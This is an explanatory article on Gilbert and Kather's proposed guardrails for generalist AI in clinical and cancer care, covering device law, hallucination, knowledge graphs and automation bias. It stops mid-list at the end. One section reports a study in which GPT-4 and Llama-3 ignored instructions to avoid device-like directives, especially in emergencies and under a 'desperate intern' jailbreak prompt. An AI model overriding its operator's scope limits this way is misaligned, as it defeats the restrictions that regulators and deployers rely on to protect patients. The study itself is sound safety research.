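# Stephen Gilbert and Jakob Nikolas Kather on guardrails for generalist AI in clinical and cancer care

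## Why generalist AI does not fit rules written for narrow medical devices

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science, and Jakob Nikolas Kather, an oncologist and professor of clinical artificial intelligence, work at the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health at TU Dresden. Since 2024 they have argued in joint papers that general-purpose medical AI does not fit the rules for medical devices, and have proposed technical, clinical and legal safeguards for it.

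Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers train them on large amounts of text to predict words, and the trained models can answer questions and follow instructions. Generalist medical AI (GMAI) is a broader idea, a single model that handles many medical tasks and many kinds of data, including tasks it was not specifically trained for.

In law, a medical device is a product, which can be software, meant for a medical use such as diagnosis or treatment. It must meet safety rules before it can be sold. Whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the manufacturer declares. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reaching the last mile?* that a wooden popsicle stick is a food accessory, while an identical stick meant for holding down the tongue during an examination is a medical device.

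The declared purpose also determines how much the manufacturer has to prove. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa, the second lowest of four. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upward, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by an outside body, all of which start from a statement of what the product is for.

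### The argument of the 2024 commentary

A narrow cancer tool might only flag polyps in endoscopy videos. Its maker can test it on videos in which specialists have already marked the polyps, count the misses and false alarms, and show the results to a regulator. *Cancer treatment* (2024), TU Dresden's account of Gilbert and Kather's first joint commentary on the subject, describes a different kind of system. For a patient with colorectal cancer, one generalist model could interpret the endoscopy videos, the pathology slides and the health record. A doctor could then ask it questions that draw on all three, and nobody could list those questions in advance.

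The commentary itself, Gilbert and Kather's *Guardrails for the use of generalist AI in cancer care* (2024), appeared in *Nature Reviews Cancer* in April 2024 and runs to two pages. Its argument, as the abstract and the university present it, has three steps:

1. Approval presupposes a defined and fixed purpose, a specific set of clinical indications (the conditions for which doctors may use the product) and a target population. A manufacturer who wants to extend any of these afterwards has to go through the quality and regulatory procedures again.
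2. A generalist model has no such fixed purpose, indications or population. It adapts to new questions and can handle some of them without any training examples, which makes it hard to validate.
3. Policymakers therefore have to adapt the rules radically, block generalist models, or force them onto narrower tracks.

The first step describes device law fairly. The second is too strong, because a device's purpose is set by the manufacturer's declaration, not by the model. A company could declare a dozen purposes for one model and test each of them, but it would struggle to show that the model stays within those purposes once doctors have it. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* identifies the same difficulty. Under the EU regulation, a provider must define, estimate, mitigate and monitor the risks of its product, and an LLM's general abilities disrupt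 that process even after the provider has adapted the model to one medical task. The second step holds if it is amended to rest on this difficulty. It then also covers models that somebody has tried to make narrow, which is more than the commentary needs.

According to the university's account, all international frameworks excluded generalist models at the time. This is now partly out of date. In 2025 South Korea became the first country to issue guidelines for approving generative AI devices, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. But a generative device can still have a narrow purpose, so the guidelines do not show that any country will approve a generalist model. Regulators in the UK and US are still planning their approach. The UK regulator published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a set of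 recommendations for a future framework, in September. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was planning a policy on generative AI in devices and had received hundreds of comments.

The third step overlooks the possibility that governments will keep the rules as they are and not enforce them. The commentary's "stark choice" assumes that policymakers will choose, but most did not in the first couple of years after it was published, and unapproved products went on sale during that time.

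### Approving the model and restricting the prompts

If the rules stay unchanged, Gilbert sees one way for regulators to approve a generalist model as a medical device, which is to restrict the range of clinical prompts users may give it. Users might be allowed to ask the colorectal model about polyps and tumour stage, for example, but not about the patient's heart medication.

According to the university's account, Gilbert objects that this hybrid restricts models that can address new questions to narrow uses, under rules whose writers did not anticipate the technology. He wants policymakers to decide specifically how to proceed, without excluding the models' ability to answer questions they were not designed for. The benefit he fears losing matters only if the models answer such questions well enough to be useful, and neither the commentary's abstract nor the university's account offers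 evidence on whether they do.

A more basic doubt is whether the restriction would hold. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) ran the most direct test so far in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. They used the US rules for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment. Such software is not regulated as a device if, among other conditions, it supports the clinician's judgement without issuing a specific directive and lets the clinician review the basis of its advice. In an emergency there is no time for that review, so under the FDA's guidance software that advises on emergencies is a device.

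The researchers wrote these limits into an instruction and gave it to two models, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Each model was to act as a support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation, and to avoid specific directives, especially in acute illness. The researchers then made three requests in turn:

- a question about preventive care for a hypothetical patient
- a question about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the specialty)
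- a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do, as a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get a model past its instructions

Each model answered each request 25 times, five times for each of five specialties. The first run used model versions from May 2024. For the journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), the team added versions from October 2024 and a longer instruction with 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of final answers that amounted to device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment.

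| Request | GPT-4, short instruction | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short instruction | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instruction worked on routine questions, although Llama-3 first produced some device-like text and then replaced it with an apology. In emergencies, the instruction failed completely with GPT-4 and about half the time with Llama-3, and the 48 examples changed neither result. The jailbreak was mostly unnecessary. Llama-3's jump from 36% to 76% is hard to interpret because each percentage is based on only 25 answers, but it does not support the idea that longer instructions solve the problem.

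The test measures whether a model stays within its permitted scope, not whether its advice is harmful. A model that recommends naloxone for an opioid overdose breaks its instruction even though the advice is right. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because their list includes Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

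Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test in print with current ones, which may well follow instructions better. The FDA also revised the guidance behind the test in January 2026. Under a new policy of enforcement discretion, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Some answers that counted as violations in 2024 might pass today. The emergency answers probably would not, because the agency still oversees software that influences time-critical care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026).

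The experiment does not rule out the hybrid option, because Weissman and colleagues tried only written instructions, the simplest form of restriction. They list the lack of other prompting methods as a limitation. A developer could also put a second program between model and user to block answers outside the approved purpose, or replace the free text box with a fixed menu of questions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats advice beyond a feature's declared function as a risk in its own right, which developers should test for even where the advice is technically correct. A fixed menu would almost certainly keep the model within its approved purpose, but it would leave so little of the model's general ability that Gilbert's objection would apply in full. A useful hybrid would have to restrict the model more reliably than written instructions do and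 preserve more of its general ability than a fixed menu would, and no published test shows how far that is possible.

### Use that regulators cannot prevent

According to TU Dresden, Gilbert and Kather expect both patients and clinicians to use general-purpose models and unapproved decision-support software, and they consider this "impossible to prevent". This counts mainly against the option of blocking such tools. Because they expect this use, they conclude that the physician has to stay central, as an informed interpreter of the models' output.

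People do seem to behave as the premise claims. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* describes health care providers increasingly adopting LLMs for clinical decisions, although the makers do not offer them for that use. Members of the public do the same for decisions about their own health, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Warnings are not stopping them, partly because few AI answers still include one. EMARKETER reported on a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical queries carried a disclaimer in 2022 and 1% did in 2025.

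Still, "impossible to prevent" is much less true of suppliers than of users. Authorities can't watch what a patient types at home, but they can act against a company that sells a product with medical claims, or against the app store that distributes it. The inference about physicians also covers only half of the premise, since a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight has no physician there to interpret the answer.

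General chatbots are hard to regulate as medical devices because their makers mostly declare no medical purpose. Weissman and colleagues point out that this is why the FDA does not regulate most LLMs. The intended-purpose rule therefore favours a developer who disclaims any medical use, even when people use the product for medical advice anyway, over one who openly claims a broad medical use and has to prove it.

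One response is to judge a product by what it does rather than by its declared purpose. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, already includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should treat it as an unregulated device. In December 2025, Gilbert, Kather and three co-authors argued in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer et al., 2025) that LLMs with therapy-like functions should fall under device law, citing documented harms that include suicides. This position is firmer than that of Gilbert and Kather's April 2024 commentary, which treated uncontrolled use as a fact to work around, because the later paper places duties on those who supply the model.

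### Enforcing the law in the clear cases

In August 2024, Gilbert and Kather published a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* with Oscar Freyer and Isabella Wiest, *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024). It applies the argument of a paper Gilbert wrote with other co-authors, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), to products already on the market. According to TU Dresden's *Safe use of large language models in medicine* (2024), the four regard an application as a medical device under both EU and US law if it offers laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. They concede that the law is ambiguous in places and that LLMs are difficult to approve, partly because their answers vary and they hallucinate (make plausible statements that are false or unsupported). But they consider some products on sale to be clearly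 medical devices, and say the authorities have a responsibility to act on those.

Gilbert argues that suitable methods for evaluating the new technology must be combined with enforcement of current law against clearly unsafe apps. Enforcement without a workable route to approval would amount to blocking, the second of the three choices in the April commentary, and would fall hardest on developers willing to submit evidence. According to the review, if regulators are afraid to enforce the rules in a market dominated by large technology companies, harm to laypeople will eventually force belated action, which will also damage the prospects of useful applications.

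*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025), which Kather did not co-write, reports a search for clear cases and lists 16 applications, 11 of them for laypeople. On 7 November 2024, the team searched the Google Play store, Apple's App Store and OpenAI's GPT Store, pairing words such as "doctor" and "therapy" with "AI", "LLM" and "GPT". They also searched the web and added examples from their own files. None of the 16 applications had approval as a medical device in the EU or the US, and the team found no evidence that either jurisdiction had enforced its rules against such a product.

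The list is only a selection, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Not every entry needs approval, since the list includes a clinical documentation tool and a World Health Organization assistant that gives general health information. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a larger count of 1,055 customised health chatbots available in September 2024, none of them approved in the EU, the US or Australia, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts such as doctors or nurses.

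Freyer and colleagues then take one app apart, and call it an extreme example. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, from a company in Hong Kong, had an estimated 5 million downloads and had ranked among the top 50 free health and fitness apps in the five largest EU countries. Besides logging blood pressure, it offers an "AI Doctor" that runs on GPT-4, with a choice of specialist characters and a credit system that rations questions. Two reviewers tried three invented cases on it, and two physicians assessed the answers:

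- For chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the app suggested an appointment with a cardiologist and rest. The physicians wanted immediate medical attention.
- For chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, it suggested jet lag, with light exercise among the remedies. It never mentioned a blood clot in the lung.
- A user with a cancer gene and a sister recently dead of cancer wrote of not being able to go on. The app recommended a talk with a health professional about genetic testing and did not address the despair.

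Three conversations are too few to estimate reliably how often the app fails. They are enough for the legal point, because a product that introduces itself as a cardiologist and proposes treatment has a medical purpose even if it opens with a disclaimer. Gilbert declares that he holds share options in Ada Health, which makes a symptom-assessment app and could gain if unapproved rivals left the market. His interest has no bearing on whether the app in these conversations missed a possible clot.

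In the same paper, the authors call for unsafe products to be taken off the market before the new rules exist. But they also write that enforcement needs public and political confidence in the law, and is unlikely to go ahead while people regard the rules as unbalanced. They are probably right that an app like this one would be unacceptable under any plausible set of rules, so a regulator need not wait for the new ones.

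Beyond the clear cases, the rules quickly get difficult to apply. Gilbert and Freyer, again without Kather, wrote *Innovating global regulatory frameworks for generative AI in medical devices* (2026) with Ong, Ning and 12 others. In the preprint, *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025), they expect enforcement to get harder as prices fall and as models that anyone can download and modify approach the best commercial ones on medical tasks. They also compare whether an AI scribe, which turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note, would count as a medical device in three jurisdictions, and answer "no" for the US, "probable" for the UK and "possible" for the EU. The model has to interpret clinical information to write the note, and the next doctor may act on what it wrote.

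## Hallucination and answers that cannot be checked

If an AI scribe adds a symptom that the patient never mentioned, the next doctor to read the note has no easy way to tell. Gilbert, Kather and Aidan Hogan, a computer scientist at the University of Chile, addressed this kind of error in *Augmented non-hallucinating large language models as medical information curators* (April 2024), published the same month as Gilbert and Kather's cancer commentary. They proposed connecting LLMs to structured databases of medical facts. They argued for this approach but ran no experiment, so the evidence for and against it has to come from other people's measurements.

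### Four separate faults

The authors list about a dozen properties that limit LLMs. Four of them bear directly on whether a doctor can rely on an answer:

- Hallucination: the model invents a plausible fact.
- Opaqueness: the model gives no explanation and no provenance, meaning a record of where the information came from.
- Staleness: the information is out of date.
- Non-determinism: the model answers the same question differently depending on the time, the wording or the language.

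An answer can have any of these faults without the others. For example, a model might give the correct dose of a drug but cite an article that does not exist. The doctor then cannot verify the dose without looking it up from scratch.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, show that a model's statements can be true even when the passages it cites are irrelevant. Eighteen medical experts checked answers from GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Both models could cite passages that a search had fetched for them. GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when it cited relevant passages and 95.2% of the time when it cited irrelevant ones, which suggests that it answered mostly from its training rather than from the passages. The experts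 called a passage irrelevant if it supported none of the essential points of a reference answer, so some of these passages may still have supported a less important statement. Llama produced 38% of its references itself instead of taking them from the fetched passages, and the experts could not trace 77% of those.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency doesn't guarantee truth. *Do No Harm?* (2026) reports a trade-off between accuracy and consistency among open medical models, but two models don't fit that pattern. Galactica had the highest accuracy score and some of the most stable answers, while BioMistral was among the least accurate and its answers varied the most. Developers probably have to measure accuracy and consistency separately.

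In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) define medical hallucination differently, as any misleading medical content from a model. Their taxonomy includes outdated references and fabricated sources. A fix for invented facts could therefore succeed by Gilbert's definition but leave much of what they count as hallucination.

### Joining a language model to a knowledge graph

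The paper begins with the problem that medical records are full of free text that software other than LLMs cannot process reliably. For example, "cold" can refer to a body temperature, the weather or acute rhinitis. LLMs are good at turning such text into structured entries, but Gilbert and colleagues object that these models lack a "model of truth" and have limited ability to check their own accuracy.

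A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as labelled relations between entities. In the authors' example, "has symptom" joins "COVID-19" to "fever". Software can query the graph, and many graphs also include rules for deducing new facts from the stored ones. The authors admit that graphs are inflexible and sometimes grossly simplify medicine, but they argue that graphs and LLMs are each strong in many areas where the other is weak. Kather had already supported keeping facts outside the model in a 2023 paper he co-wrote, *Large language models should be used as scientific reasoning engines, not knowledge databases*.

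The paper describes three ways to join the two:

1. The LLM builds the graph, by extracting entities and relations from text. The authors cite graphs for diet and for precision medicine.
2. The graph supports the LLM. Software can look up facts and add them to the prompt, or use the graph afterwards to verify or explain the answer. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching material from an outside source and giving it to a model so that its answer rests on that material.
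3. The two work side by side, or developers merge them into one system. SapBERT, for example, combines a language model trained on PubMed with a large database of medical terms.

The most ambitious proposal is a graph for each patient, as part of a "digital twin". An LLM would convert the patient's old records into a graph once, and software would then check what the LLM extracts from each new consultation against that graph.

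If an LLM builds the graph, its errors can end up in the graph, and the later check compares one model output with another. The authors do not address this circularity. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a similar step in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from each consultation before writing the clinical note. Across 25 notes it made 25 major hallucinations, which could change diagnosis or treatment, against 4 with a structured prompt that skipped the extraction. This was one prompt on a model that is now old, but it suggests that somebody has to check a patient graph before using it to check anything else.

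The authors compare the approaches in a table, which reads as follows in simplified wording:

| Property | LLM alone | Graph alone | Does combining them help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | High | None | Yes |
| Opaqueness | High | Low | Yes |
| Staleness | High | Neutral | No |
| Bias | High | Neutral | No |
| Energy and ethical costs | High | Neutral | No |
| Weakness on specialised topics | Substantial | Low | Yes |
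| Avoidance of controversial topics | High | Low | Yes |
| Non-determinism | High | Low | Yes |
| Indecision when information conflicts | High | Low | Yes |
| Ease of use | High | Low | Yes |
| Reasoning from context | Limited to moderate | None | Yes |
| Suitable medical information tasks | Low-risk only | Only those that need no reasoning from context | Potentially moderate-risk ones that need such reasoning |

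These ratings are the authors' judgements and are not based on measurements. A rating of "none" for hallucination is fair only if somebody has verified the graph's contents.

The table's row on bias also conflicts with the rest of the paper. It shows no improvement from combining the two, yet the text recommends the combination particularly for tasks where bias control is critical. TU Dresden's *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024) also said the combination could help reduce bias. The table is more believable, because a graph built from research that underrepresents some patients will underrepresent them too. The table's entry on staleness looks too pessimistic, because a curator can quickly correct one relation in a graph, while a fact inside a trained model is much harder to replace.

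The last row matters most for regulation, but the authors do not say which tasks count as moderate-risk. Gilbert told the university that combined systems are more likely to win early approval from conservative regulators. This is plausible because a regulator can inspect a graph. However, he named no approved product as evidence.

### An illustration with an invented drug

Suppose a doctor asks about a patient with colorectal cancer, and the model answers that drug D works against tumours with mutation M. Software rewrites the answer in the graph's format ("drug D, effective against, tumours with mutation M") and searches for a match.

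When this works, the graph contains the opposite relation, that M makes tumours resistant to D, with a link to the trial that established it. The software flags the hallucinated claim and shows the doctor the trial as the source for the correction.

The check can fail in at least three ways:

- A relation is missing. A trial published last month showed that D works against M, but nobody has added it to the graph. If the software flags every claim without a match, it flags a true one. If it lets such claims through, it will let inventions through as well.
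- A relation is outdated. The graph still lists D as effective although a later trial found that it is not. The software passes the claim and attaches a source, so the doctor now has more reason to believe something false.
- The fact is true but the patient is wrong. D does work against M, but the model misread the pathology report and this patient's tumour does not have the mutation. A graph of general medical knowledge cannot reveal the mistake.

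The wrong-patient error is probably the hardest to notice, because the statement about the drug is correct. A patient graph could catch it, unless the LLM made the same mistake when it built the graph.

*CuraView* (2026) describes a working system of roughly this kind, which uses a graph to check hospital discharge summaries. Its developers ran it on summaries that Meditron-7B, an open medical model, generated for 25 patients. The system flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%), 38 of them as invented facts. No physician confirmed the flags, so the 29% is one model's estimate of another model's errors.

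### Searching a graph or searching text

Most medical RAG systems search ordinary text. The developer splits guidelines, articles and textbooks into passages, and software turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. The software also turns the question into a vector, fetches the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt.

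Gilbert and colleagues prefer graphs because vector search does not yet provide the verifiable "model of truth" that many medical records require. Vector search can retrieve a passage that is close in meaning to the question but concerns a different drug. A graph stores each relation as one definite claim that software can match. They also consider vector search a poorer complement to an LLM because it lacks a graph's structured reasoning. But they concede that vector search was the leading area of research and may improve until graphs have no advantage.

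The 2025 experiment with 18 experts supports their doubts about text. Kim, Sohn and colleagues had the software fetch 16 passages per question. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none were. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors by 6 percentage points, from 68%. However, poor engineering caused part of the problem. Once the team filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, retrieval raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on one set of exam questions. GPT-4o gained up to 6.6 points on the hardest set and nothing where it already scored well.

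A narrower collection of text is easier to search. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, used a single patient-education website and found 93% of the right documents within the top seven results. That figure overstates the method's performance, because GPT-3.5 generated the questions from the website's pages. Finding the right sentence within a document was harder, at 72.5%.

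None of these results shows that a graph would have done better. *Ontology Learning and Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) reviews comparisons in which graphs are more interpretable and better at questions that require linking several facts, while vector search remains competitive on detailed questions about one fact. Hybrids of the two may be best overall. *Self-MedRAG* (2026) notes that graphs are also more work to build, run and maintain. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier system for querying structured medical databases needed extra mechanisms to handle "why" and "when" questions.

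Gilbert and colleagues expect different clinical uses to need different kinds of retrieval, and this prediction has held up better than their general preference for graphs. A graph suits matching drugs to mutations, but the letters are probably a better source for finding out why a patient's previous doctor stopped chemotherapy in March.

### "Non-hallucinating" and the measured rates

The paper's title is stronger than its text supports. The authors concede that even combined systems may make "important inaccuracies" when they automate medical information tasks, and they propose two features to help physicians handle them. One is a screen for quality control and sign-off, as in Microsoft's Nuance Dragon software. The other is a label that grades how reliable each piece of information is and flags what a person should verify. Any fault in whatever produces the labels would also affect the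 labels, so the outdated relation about drug D might well get a high grade. Whether physicians would catch the remaining errors is a separate empirical question.

The 2026 review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* proposes that anyone who presents a model as hallucination-resistant should have to demonstrate that resistance on tests designed for hallucination. The 2024 paper tests no system, so it would not meet that standard.

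Measured hallucination rates vary widely with the task and the unit counted. Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors review GPT-4's clinical notes and found that 1.47% of 12,999 sentences had no support in the consultation. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucinations in about 71% of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash outputs about chest X-rays. That figure comes from automated keyword matching and counts whole outputs rather than sentences, so the gap between the two rates is smaller than it looks. The 450 notes in Asgari and colleagues' study contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or about two for every five notes.

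Of those 191 sentences, 84 were major, or nearly one for every five notes. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, but only a sixth of these omissions were major. The team was improving prompts for its own product and reused the same 25 consultations throughout, so the rates may not apply to other clinics. The results still show that a prompt's wording matters, since a revised prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 across 25 notes with the same model and no graph.

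### Whether better models will be enough

Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge a rival view that LLMs alone can become accurate enough for fully automated documentation and even medical decisions. On this view, training LLMs on medical data and refining the models would remove the need to return to older technology.

The evidence is against relying on medical training to prevent hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the median rate of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. General models are often much larger, which could explain the gap, but *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared general and medical image-and-text models in two pairs matched for size. The general model did better in both pairs, on all five kinds of medical image.

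The case for better general models is stronger. In the test by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, Gemini-2.5 Pro went from 87.6% to over 97% when the researchers had it reason step by step. A gain that large without a graph is the best evidence for this rival view, although it comes from a benchmark, not a clinic.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess instead of declining to answer when they cannot answer a question correctly. Its test covers general factual knowledge and is not a medical test. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each rate is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it gave a wrong answer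 to fewer than 5% of all questions.

Hallucination rates can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Even so, a hospital that simply bought a leading model could get one that guesses on about half of the questions it can't answer.

Even if a model never guessed, a doctor who received a correct answer without a usable source would still have to trust it or look it up. GPT-4o's irrelevant citations show that a list of references does not solve this problem. The need to verify answers is a better argument for outside sources than hallucination is, because it does not weaken as models become more accurate. It supports well-built text retrieval as much as graphs, as long as somebody checks that the cited passage backs the claim.

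## Physician oversight, automation bias and validation before use

In Gilbert and Kather's view, the physician checks the AI's answers, acting as the interpreter that TU Dresden describes. This assumes that physicians will usually notice when an answer is wrong. If they do not, their signature assigns responsibility for the error but does not stop it from reaching the patient.

The main reason to doubt the assumption is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should have been questioned. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. From outside, automation bias can look the same as justified trust or a shortage of time. A doctor may accept a correct dose because the system is nearly always right, or may know that the dose needs checking but have a full waiting room. Scheduling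 fewer patients can help the hurried doctor, but it would do little for a doctor who sees no reason to check.

To isolate automation bias, a study needs advice known to be wrong, enough time for doctors to check it, and a record of what they would have decided alone.

### Drafted replies to cancer patients

An early study from cancer care had such a record but no planted errors. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer messages from invented cancer patients. GPT-4 generated 100 cases, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Each physician handled 26 messages, first writing replies unaided and then editing GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

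The physicians saw a risk of severe harm from the unedited draft in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. The physicians still felt that the draft made them more efficient in 77% of cases.

The physicians' edited replies were close to GPT-4's drafts in length and content. Unaided replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited replies 160. The content of the edited replies differed significantly from what the physicians had written alone. GPT-4 was less likely than the physicians to tell patients to come in for an examination, and more likely to give them general education and self-care advice. Agreement between physicians rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias and anchoring (staying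 too close to the first suggestion one sees).

That suspicion is reasonable, but the study can't confirm it. An edited draft will resemble the original even if the editor read every word critically, and a physician might rightly prefer 160 informative words to 34. The harm figures describe the unedited drafts, so they don't show how many dangerous passages the physicians missed.

### Experiments with wrong advice

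The review cites a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not involve an LLM, as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

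*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

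The physicians who received flawed advice on half their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received correct advice on every case, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. The effect on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice the average across all cases. Physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main explanation. Part of the gap reflects the benefit of correct advice that the first group did not get on half their cases. Because no group worked without AI, the trial cannot show how many physicians gave up a diagnosis they would have reached alone.

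Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured this directly. Kather is a co-author. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer unaided.
2. The physician saw the answer given by CORA, a RAG system running on the open model Llama-4 Scout, with the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer.
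3. The physician kept or changed the original choice.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
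| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Overall, the physicians kept their right answer in 31 of 48 cases where CORA was wrong, which Chanda and colleagues point out is far from deferring indiscriminately. But when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, the physicians gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. Doctors need citations to verify an answer, but here the citations seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing.

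The 35% is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

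Evidence from ordinary consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is evidence against physicians simply copying the model's output. But the comparison pools all the notes, so it provides little evidence about what physicians do when the model is wrong.

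CORA answered about 86% of the questions in the eligible pool correctly, so the physicians would probably have scored higher if they had accepted every answer. Giving the physician the last word therefore seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat on exam questions. But an exam question supplies all the facts and has one right option. In a clinic, the physician may know that the record omits last month's scan or that the patient refuses chemotherapy, and the experiment could not measure the value of that knowledge.

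### Helping physicians to question the output

In *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, Truhn and Kather (2026) have since set out what physicians would need to act as interpreters. They accept that research has documented automation bias and anchoring, citing the mammography experiment, and warn that over-reliance lets errors spread and may erode doctors' skills. They want clinicians to build habits such as verifying the evidence behind a summary, checking dates and earlier treatments, and deciding when to involve someone else. They also want software to show the source passages and calculations before the recommendation, require an extra confirmation for high-risk actions and log every human edit.

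Showing the evidence first is sensible, but the dermatology experiment did not test it, because the physicians saw CORA's answer and its sources together. The experiment did include other precautions. The physicians committed to an answer before seeing CORA's and had to rate every source before revising it, and the software highlighted relevant sentences. Few clinics could demand that much checking for every question, and it still failed in 15 of 23 cases, so making physicians look at the sources is probably not enough.

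Gilbert has approached the problem through the duties of manufacturers. He led the team behind a 2026 guide in *NEJM AI*, which he wrote with Rebecca Mathias and five others, but not Kather. According to TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), the team found that approval requirements only partly address the risks that arise from how people use AI devices. The team identified seven such risks: misread outputs, miscalibrated trust, automation bias, deskilling, technostress (strain caused by the technology), indication creep, and errors after a system changes or switches modes. Miscalibrated trust includes ignoring good advice as well as following bad advice. Indication creep means users gradually extend a device's use beyond its approved purpose.

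The guide asks manufacturers and the evaluators of their products to:

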